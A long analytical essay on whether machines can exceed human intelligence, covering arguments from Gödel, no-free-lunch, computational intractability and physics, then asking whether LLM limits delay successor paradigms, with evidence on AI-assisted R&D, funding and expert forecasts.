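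Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, applies this kind of result to LLMs, including those that work with a proof checker. Further training doesn't remove the limit, because the retrained model is a new system with an unprovable statement of its own. The draft wrongly assumes that a program can always decide whether such a system can derive a given statement, but Gödel's theorem establishes the limit without that assumption wherever the theorem's conditions hold. Buono considers the objection that people are finite too and concedes that the limit is "not unique to LLMs".

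The philosopher J. R. Lucas denied that people share this limit. In *Minds, machines and Gödel* (1961), Lucas argues that we can see that G is true by following the reasoning above, while the machine can't prove it. Since this works for any machine, Lucas concludes that the mind is not a machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if the argument succeeded, it would also show that no machine could have the same cognitive abilities as a human, even in principle.

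The physicist Roger Penrose later developed a more careful version of the argument. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of it, which imagines a mathematician and goes roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of her reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F.
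3. She therefore knows that the Gödel statement of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove that statement. She has gone beyond the system that was supposed to capture her, so no such system exists.

The usual reply is to deny step 2. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. She may know this for a short list of axioms, but she can't establish it just by inspecting a system as complicated as her own brain. Experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system of logic that he thought was sound, but Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

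People also contradict themselves, and Gödel's theorem doesn't restrict an inconsistent system. Or the mind might be a consistent machine whose program we can't identify. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve, and his theorem doesn't determine which is true.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave a neat reply in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas would contradict himself if he did. This doesn't show that Lucas was less intelligent than his readers. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls Lucas's argument "a thoroughly dead horse", and few logicians would defend it today.

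Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that people can know the truth of certain statements that a given machine can't prove. A machine with that gap could still be better than people at physics, medicine and most of mathematics.

### No learner is best in every possible world

A machine that can compute an answer may still be unable to learn it. In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved that every learning method has the same error on cases it hasn't seen, when that error is averaged over all possible worlds. This general limit on learning is known as the no-free-lunch theorem.

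Suppose someone records whether the sun rises on each of ten days. There are 1,024 possible records, and the theorem counts each one equally. After nine sunrises, only two records remain possible, one with a sunrise on the tenth day and one without, so either prediction about that day is right in half of the remaining cases. The same is true whatever happened on the first nine days, so past observations never improve the prediction.

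*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that nothing can learn "in general", because a method that does well on some tasks must do badly on others. This is correct if "general" means every conceivable task, but most conceivable tasks have no patterns to learn. For example, there are about 10²³⁶ black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and nearly all of them look like static on an old television. A network that recognises handwriting must do badly on static in exchange, but nobody needs it to read static.

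Learning works in practice because the world has patterns and learners come with preferences, called inductive biases, that suit those patterns. Both brains and neural networks have them. If the theorem prevented machines from learning, it would prevent people from learning too. It also doesn't imply that evolution gave us the best possible biases for our world. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists exceptions to the theorem, including problems in which competitors improve against one another, as game-playing programs do in self-play.

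### A proof that learning to be human-like is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim a stronger result about people in particular. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so some program could reproduce it. They then try to prove that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

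They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Each item of data is a situation s together with something that a person might do in it. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set that would be human-like in situation s. Dr Ingenia needs a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

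The fraction on the right is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The extra term ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n, where n is the length of the situation's description. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 are human-like, the program has to pick a human-like one slightly more than 1 percent of the time. Dr Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time.

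The proof starts from a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara studied in 2022. The input is a collection of strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Hirahara proved that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that most experts believe have no fast solution.

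Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could give it Hirahara's strings as "situations" and their labels as "behaviours", then test the resulting program on new strings. If the program beat chance, a short program must predict the labels, and if it kept failing, no short program does. She would have solved Hirahara's puzzle quickly, so her fast method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" of a human mind.

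Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. The problem is supposed to involve data on human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that works on any data a fast program can generate. A method that learns how people behave might fail on Hirahara's strings, whose labels could come from a scrambling procedure designed to hide every usable pattern. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which researchers already knew.

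Guerzhoy points out that the proof would work equally well with "labels on photographs" in place of "human behaviour". It would then show that no network can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, though networks have done this well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn. One might try to show this from the fact that people can carry out algorithms, such as encrypting a message. But people do complicated calculations on paper, and if the data include the written steps, learning becomes easier. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody could learn to predict the encrypted message, and the failure would have little to do with intelligence. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human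 behaviour is easy to learn, and claims only that the theorem leaves open whether it is hard.

LLMs predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, so they appear to meet the theorem's very low standard for success. van Rooij and colleagues hold that successes in simple situations can't scale up to the complexity of human life. Even if they are right, their theorem is about resembling people, not outperforming them. AlphaZero, for example, surpassed the best human players without learning to play like them.

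### Landgrebe and Smith on a changing world

Landgrebe and Smith base their case against machine intelligence on the way the world changes. They borrow an example from the economist Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But a single player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of her original money, a loss of about 5 percent a round. Mathematicians call a process like this non-ergodic, because the average over the group doesn't describe what happens to any one person over time.

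Landgrebe and Smith argue that human minds and societies are non-ergodic in very complicated ways, so the situations a machine faces will never follow the pattern of its training data. If so, good results on past data don't guarantee good results in the future.

People have no such guarantee either, and they also learn from the past. A non-ergodic process can also be manageable. If the player stakes only a quarter of her money each time, each round multiplies her wealth by 1.125 or 0.9, and she gains about 0.6 percent a round in the long run. Landgrebe and Smith rightly warn that the gamble is much simpler than real complex systems. But brains cope with real complex systems well enough to show that some physical systems can do so.

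They also answer a common opposing argument, that a computer could simulate a brain because the brain is physical and computers can simulate any physical system. They agree that the brain is physical, but object that nobody could measure the starting state of its roughly 10²⁶ particles and that an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events in an open world. The measurement problem is a serious obstacle to copying a brain particle by particle. The second objection concedes too much, because one simulated course of events in a scientist's brain would be as intelligent as the scientist. A machine also doesn't have to copy a brain to be intelligent, since evolution produced brains without having a model of anything.

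### How much room physics leaves above the brain

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, contains some 86 billion neurons and runs on about 20 watts. Its existence proves that human-level intelligence is physically possible, though it doesn't prove that a digital computer can reach that level.

The brain is also unlikely to be the best thinking system that physics allows. It uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and it had to fit through a birth canal, grow from a fertilised egg and run on the food our ancestors could find. A machine doesn't have to meet any of these conditions.

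| | Human brain | Electronic machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest signals | About 120 metres a second | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Switching rate | At most about 1,000 times a second | Billions of times a second |
| Power | 20 watts | About 700 watts for one leading AI chip of 2022, with no fixed limit on the number of chips |
| Lasting memory | From about 10⁹ bits, judging by what people can recall, to 10¹⁶, counting synapses | About 10¹³ bits on one ordinary drive, with no fixed limit on the number of drives |
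| Copying an expert | Decades of training for each person | Minutes |

A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres a second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In the same time, light in an optical fibre travels 300 kilometres. A machine spread across a small country could therefore exchange signals between its parts about as quickly as the two sides of a brain do.

The brain's great advantage is energy efficiency. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match what the brain does, though the true figure could be a hundred times higher or lower. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about that many but uses 35 times as much power as a brain. The brain is still far from the physical limit. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at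 most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Even if every operation needed 1,000 erasures, the same power could support thousands of times more operations than Carlsmith's estimate.

The ability to copy what a machine has learned may matter more than any of this. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in under five minutes. Once one machine has learned a skill, thousands can have it the same day, whereas every human surgeon has to train from the beginning.

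Faster hardware isn't the same as greater intelligence, and a pocket calculator running a million times faster would still be a calculator. But a program that matched a good scientist and ran 100 times faster would do a year of her thinking in less than four days. It would outperform her at any task that depends mainly on thinking, even if it never had an idea that was beyond her.

### A scale for intelligence

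Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence in 2007 that doesn't take people as its standard. They score an agent π, which can be any rule for choosing actions, by how much reward it earns across all the environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every such environment μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply, because it depends on weighting all environments equally.

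The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score has a maximum. Hutter had already described an ideal agent, AIXI, that reaches it. AIXI can't run on any computer because finding K in general would require solving the halting problem, but real programs can in principle get arbitrarily close to its score. Nothing in the definition implies that people score near the maximum. Many simple environments reward long arithmetic or perfect recall, and unaided people are bad at both.

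The definition gives "more intelligent than a human" a meaning, but the scale doesn't measure how far a machine that someone could build would surpass us. Nobody can calculate a person's score, and the formula ignores how much time and computing an agent uses. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that changing the language can move AIXI from the top of the scale to nearly the bottom.

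Even AIXI has to find out which environment it is in by acting and observing the results. If two closed boxes look the same and one holds a prize, no agent can tell which to open, however intelligent it is.

### The case from culture and data

The essay *Limits to Learning*, on the forum GreaterWrong, uses this need for experience to argue against sudden superintelligence. Drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, it attributes nearly everything clever that people do to culture, the knowledge that earlier generations found by trial and error and later ones copied. European explorers starved in the Arctic because they didn't know how the Inuit hunted, dressed and built shelters. Roman children were presumably as bright as modern ones, yet the West used Roman numerals for over a thousand years before getting better ones from the Arabic-speaking world.

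On this view, an individual mind has little power of its own. The essay even claims that the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans is "small to none". AlphaGo Zero could quickly surpass centuries of human experience only because self-play gave it as much data as it needed, which most of life doesn't provide. The essay asks whether a scientist should prefer an IQ of 200 or immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years, and many scientists would surely choose the papers.

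The claim about chimpanzees goes too far. In the 1970s, psychologists at Columbia University raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him about 125 signs, but he never learned to form sentences as a small child does. He had access to human culture but couldn't absorb much of it. The essay attributes this to an instinct to imitate that evolution gave humans, but an instinct that lets a brain learn language and mathematics is itself a very large difference between individuals.

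The essay's main point still stands, and it applies to machines as well as people. But an LLM starts with more of human culture than any person could read, and its copies can share what each of them discovers. They could build up a culture of their own, perhaps much faster than people did. The essay's answer to whether a machine could be more intelligent than a human is "Of course," but it disputes that a machine could get there, or take over the world, by thought alone.

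Experiments also take time. If a share w of a project consists of waiting for results, and the rest is thinking that a machine does s times faster, the project takes

w + (1 − w)/s

of its original time. With w at 60 percent, a machine that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes a ten-year project in about six years. Vaccines show how large w can be. Moderna and its partners settled on the design of their Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, after trials and manufacturing. A better scientist can save time by choosing more informative experiments, but no one can learn whether a vaccine protects people for five years in much less than five years without a reliable substitute for waiting.

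Extra thought barely helps with some problems. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can always force a draw, so no machine can beat her. Extra thought helps more in weather forecasting, but the gains come slowly. If errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days, and small errors grow even faster than that. A machine could still forecast a few days further ahead than humans can, which would be worth a great deal to a farmer, but neither could forecast the weather on a particular afternoon next year.

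## Whether LLMs bring their successors closer

Even if other kinds of AI can exceed people, the limits of LLMs could mean that such AI is a long way off. People who think so argue that AGI needs a new paradigm, a basic method as different from the LLM as the LLM was from what came before, and that nobody knows how to find one. Whether this makes AGI distant depends on how long such discoveries take and whether work on LLMs speeds up or delays the next one.

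### Estimating the wait

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander grants for the sake of argument that LLMs will never become AGI and asks how much would have to change. He expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning, which trains networks with many layers. LeCun also expects to keep deep learning. On that view, the missing advance is about as big as the transformer, which appeared nine years ago.

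To turn this into a forecast, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a while will probably last about as long again. The mathematics assumes that today is equally likely to be any point in the gap between two advances. If the gap has already lasted t₀ years, it will last more than t further years only if the part behind us is less than t₀/(t₀ + t) of the whole, so

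P(more than t further years) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

With t₀ = 9, the chance of waiting more than nine further years is 9/18, or 50 percent. The chance of waiting more than three is 9/12, or 75 percent, so the chance that the next advance arrives within three years is 25 percent. Alexander points out that people who expect LLMs to become AGI often expect that to take about three to five years too, so needing a new paradigm is not a reason to worry less.

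The answer depends heavily on where the clock starts. Alexander's own list of landmarks offers several starting points.

| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
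| Multilayer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

If the transformer is the right comparison, the rule gives a one-in-four chance of a new paradigm by 2029 (first column) and the same chance of none before 2053 (last column).

The rule uses only the age of the current gap, and no facts about AI, so it would give the same forecast for bicycle design if the last great advance there were nine years old. Someone who applied it to neural networks in 1976, nine years after the 1967 landmark, would have gotten a median forecast of 1985, but on Alexander's dates the next advance came in 2010. The rule gave a 21 percent chance of a wait at least that long, so the miss doesn't refute it, but it does show that the next advance can come decades after the median.

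Alexander thinks the true wait will be shorter because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly. Suppose it has doubled every three years since 2017 and continues to do so. If we then measure the gap in years of research work instead of calendar years, the median wait falls from nine years to under three. But this counts every researcher's work as equally productive, and discoveries often get harder. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Alexander answers that growth in a field usually offsets the added difficulty and keeps the time between advances about constant. Because AI research has grown unusually fast, he treats Lindy's Law as "a useful upper bound".

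The next advance also might not lead to AGI. If it has only a 50 percent chance of doing so, the date by which AGI has a 25 percent chance of arriving moves from three years away to nine, not counting development time. Alexander's estimate therefore refutes the claim that a new paradigm must be far off, but it is poor evidence that one is near.

### What a successor could reuse

ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander says that companies spent most of that time scaling up, and that a new paradigm could skip this stage because the computers now exist. Companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into hardware and power supplies (Fortune, 2025).

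Much of that hardware can also run other kinds of AI. AI chips are fast at multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and nearly every proposed successor to LLMs relies on that operation. The world model V-JEPA 2 and the Minecraft player Dreamer 4 both use transformers, and Hope, the Google design that learns at several speeds, consists mostly of matrix multiplication. Data centres, cooling, software for splitting a calculation across thousands of chips, and engineers who know how to keep it running would also carry over.

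A successor can even reuse an LLM's trained weights. The researchers who built Hope converted existing Llama 3 models instead of training from scratch, and AlphaProof started from a language model before it learned from its own proofs.

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, is a critic of LLMs, but his preferred alternative would also reuse deep learning. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, he described a system that would try different combinations of simple operations until it found a short program that turns each example input into the right output. This needs only one or two examples, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the program. With 50 operations to choose from, there are about 16 billion programs of six steps. If a neural network could narrow the choice to three plausible operations at each step, only 729 would remain. Chollet wants deep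 learning to supply this kind of intuition, along with common-sense knowledge, while the search does the reasoning.

Other parts of the investment might be much less useful. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one weight from memory, so companies use the same weights to answer hundreds of requests at once. If a successor kept learning while in use and had different weights for every customer, each fetched weight would serve only one customer, and most of the chip's capacity would be wasted. Storing what each customer's copy had learned in a small separate set of weights would avoid most of this waste. Designers of future systems therefore have a strong reason to choose methods that suit existing chips, whether or not those methods are the best.

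Written text also has limited value for a robot that must learn what its movements do, and a data centre cannot make a chemical reaction finish sooner. Alexander's argument works best for a successor that runs on the same chips as LLMs and learns from data that already exists or that a computer can simulate.

### LLMs as research assistants

LLMs could also help researchers find a replacement for LLMs. Someone with an unusual idea for a neural network has to read earlier work, write the code, make it run fast enough to test, fix it when training fails and compare it fairly with a well-tuned transformer. An assistant that did only the programming would let a small group try many more ideas, even if it produced no good ideas.

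LLMs can already do much of this routine work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later their scores were close to the maximum.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development (R&D) is done by AI, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August Claude was at AL4 for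 26 percent of the work and at least collaborated with people on over 90 percent. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the AL4 share was below 1 percent in February. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models did the rating. The company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is a risk and that no standard method exists. The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster the work goes. A company could assign Claude thousands of experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, and Claude's share of the work would rise even if none of them mattered.

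OpenAI made a similar claim the same month in a post called *Research acceleration*. It said it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. This was OpenAI's own measurement too, and a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully.

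The effect on the pace of research looks smaller than these figures suggest. Anthropic has said it has not seen a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes a claim that one of Anthropic's models had quadrupled the productivity of the company's staff. It guesses, with low confidence, that AI helped about as much as making every employee work 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone.

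This is partly because the stages AI doesn't speed up hold back the whole project, as clinical trials do with vaccines. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Even when staff work faster, they still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

An outside check has not settled the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusual access to the company, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help rival developers. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure about it.

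For AI progress to speed itself up, each improvement has to lead to a large enough further improvement. Suppose a 10 percent improvement in a model speeds up research enough to yield another 3 percent, which yields another 0.9 percent, and so on. The total would level off at about 14 percent. If each improvement instead led to a slightly bigger one, progress would keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues argued in September 2026 that the feedback loops are still weak, which fits the first case better. But even a weak loop brings a successor somewhat closer.

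Finding a new paradigm may also be the part of research that LLMs are worst at. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents handled all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the resulting papers. Automatic screening could also easily discard the right idea, because a new method often performs worse than a mature one at first. When Prabhudesai and colleagues compared diffusion with next-token prediction on a limited amount of text, diffusion was far behind after one pass through the data but ahead after hundreds. An agent that judged designs by a short training run would have rejected diffusion.

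### What machines have designed so far

One of the best examples of a machine-made learning method, DiscoRL, does not come from an LLM. Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this reinforcement learning rule in *Nature* in 2025. Researchers normally write such rules by hand, as Sutton and Barto did with temporal-difference learning. In DiscoRL, a second neural network uses an agent's predictions, actions and rewards to determine how the agent's predictions and choices should change. As many agents learn to play games this way, training adjusts the second network so that they receive more reward.

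The researchers first developed the rule on 57 Atari games, where it beat the leading hand-written methods, including MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. It also worked well on games not used to develop it, and a version developed on 103 games and other environments did even better. Like temporal-difference learning, the discovered rule uses an agent's later predictions to correct earlier ones. The game-playing agents were much smaller than a leading LLM, so we don't yet know whether the rule would help at that size.

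Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, does use LLMs. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best ones go into the prompt for the next round. AlphaEvolve sped up one important calculation in Gemini's training by 23 percent, which shortened the whole training run by 1 percent. Gemini therefore helped make its own full-scale training slightly cheaper. The method also needs a test that a computer can run quickly, and nobody has such a test for whether a design could lead to AGI.

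In July 2025 Yixiu Liu and colleagues reported that LLM agents had carried out 1,773 experiments on network architectures and found 106 designs that beat their starting point. The researchers called this an AlphaGo moment. But the designs were variations on a known family of recurrent layers, and the gains were small in tests on models with at most a few hundred million weights. Machines have improved parts of existing systems and, with DiscoRL, found a competitive learning rule, but they have not yet found a replacement for the LLM.

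### The money and talent that LLMs absorb

Chollet believes that LLMs have made AGI more distant. In June 2024, before reasoning models appeared, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". One reason, he said, was that OpenAI stopped publishing the details of its best work and other companies did the same. The other was that excitement about LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He said that perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI in 2015 or 2016, but that progress was faster because they explored more directions. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the 2024 remark in October 2026.

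LeCun has similarly complained that LLMs leave almost no resources for anything else. In 2024 he advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on LLMs.

Nobody can check the figure of five to ten years, because that would require knowing what researchers would have done without ChatGPT. But events have tested another prediction Chollet made in the interview. Patel said optimists expected developers to add reinforcement learning that rewarded lines of reasoning that led to correct answers, and thought this would be fairly easy. Chollet replied that the reasoning system was "the very hard and unobvious part". He also agreed that a model that solved 80 percent of his ARC puzzles within a year would "quite possibly" be on the way to AGI, as long as its training had not tried to anticipate the puzzles.

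Six months later, OpenAI's o3, an LLM trained by reinforcement learning to reason, scored 76 percent on ARC-AGI-1 within the test's cost limit and 88 percent with far more computing. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles, so it didn't clearly meet Chollet's condition. Chollet later suggested that o3 searched through possible solutions in its chain of thought, which is close to what he had said LLMs lacked. If he was right, spending on LLMs had funded a step towards his own design.

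Some companies still shared their methods. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training a reasoning model, and researchers elsewhere soon copied it. LLMs have also made investors willing to fund alternatives to them. LeCun's AMI Labs raised more than a billion dollars before it had a product, which is hard to imagine without ChatGPT. University groups have gained less from the boom, since they can't match the companies' salaries or buy as many chips.

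Alexander partly agrees with Chollet. He writes that companies won't risk trying new paradigms while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies test the proposals they already have. His forecast assumes that one of those proposals works at scale. If Chollet is right that few people have been exploring alternatives, companies may have fewer proposals to test than Alexander thinks.

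Funding could also stop. Carlini compares LLMs with the American space programme, whose share of the federal budget grew about fortyfold in the seven years after NASA's founding in 1958. The share then halved over the next five years, and after 1972 nobody walked on the Moon for more than half a century, though someone extrapolating from the 1960s might have expected bases on Mars. Carlini contrasts this with computer chips, where each generation helped engineers to design and make the next, and sales paid for the research.

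LLMs help to write the software for later models and they earn money, but their progress has also depended on rapidly growing budgets. AI has been through several "winters", when funders lost interest after earlier promises went unmet. If LLMs disappointed investors badly enough, investors might also stop funding their successors. This is probably the most serious way the limits of LLMs could delay other kinds of AI, even those that don't share the limits.

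### What researchers and forecasters expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey that people often cite as evidence that AGI is far away. Of those who answered the relevant question, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Fortune presented this as support for LeCun.

AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, about a fifth of them students and two-thirds from universities. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 percent answered those on AI with a physical body, so the 76 percent figure may come from far fewer than 475 people.

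The question was also about scaling up existing methods, so someone who expects a new design to produce AGI in ten years would answer "very unlikely", as would someone who thinks AGI is impossible. Other answers suggest that many respondents were thinking of a different route to AGI. About 62 percent thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system to use symbolic techniques, such as explicit rules and logic. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 82 percent wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop, which would make little sense if they thought AGI was impossible. The report's chapter on AI with a physical body says that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level performance or beyond.

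In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. The combined forecast for AI in general gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, that date was 2060. But when Grace and colleagues asked when machines could take over every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, yet the dates are 69 years apart, so neither deserves much confidence.

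The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026. It set a high bar for AGI, requiring a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. Combining the experts' two figures gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. The institute also said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

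In late July 2026, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. Metaculus defines general AI differently, and its requirements include assembling a complicated model car from written instructions.

Neither Metaculus nor the institute asks what kind of machine will reach the milestone, so forecasters who regard LLMs as a dead end can still name a date in the 2030s or 2040s if they expect something else to replace them.
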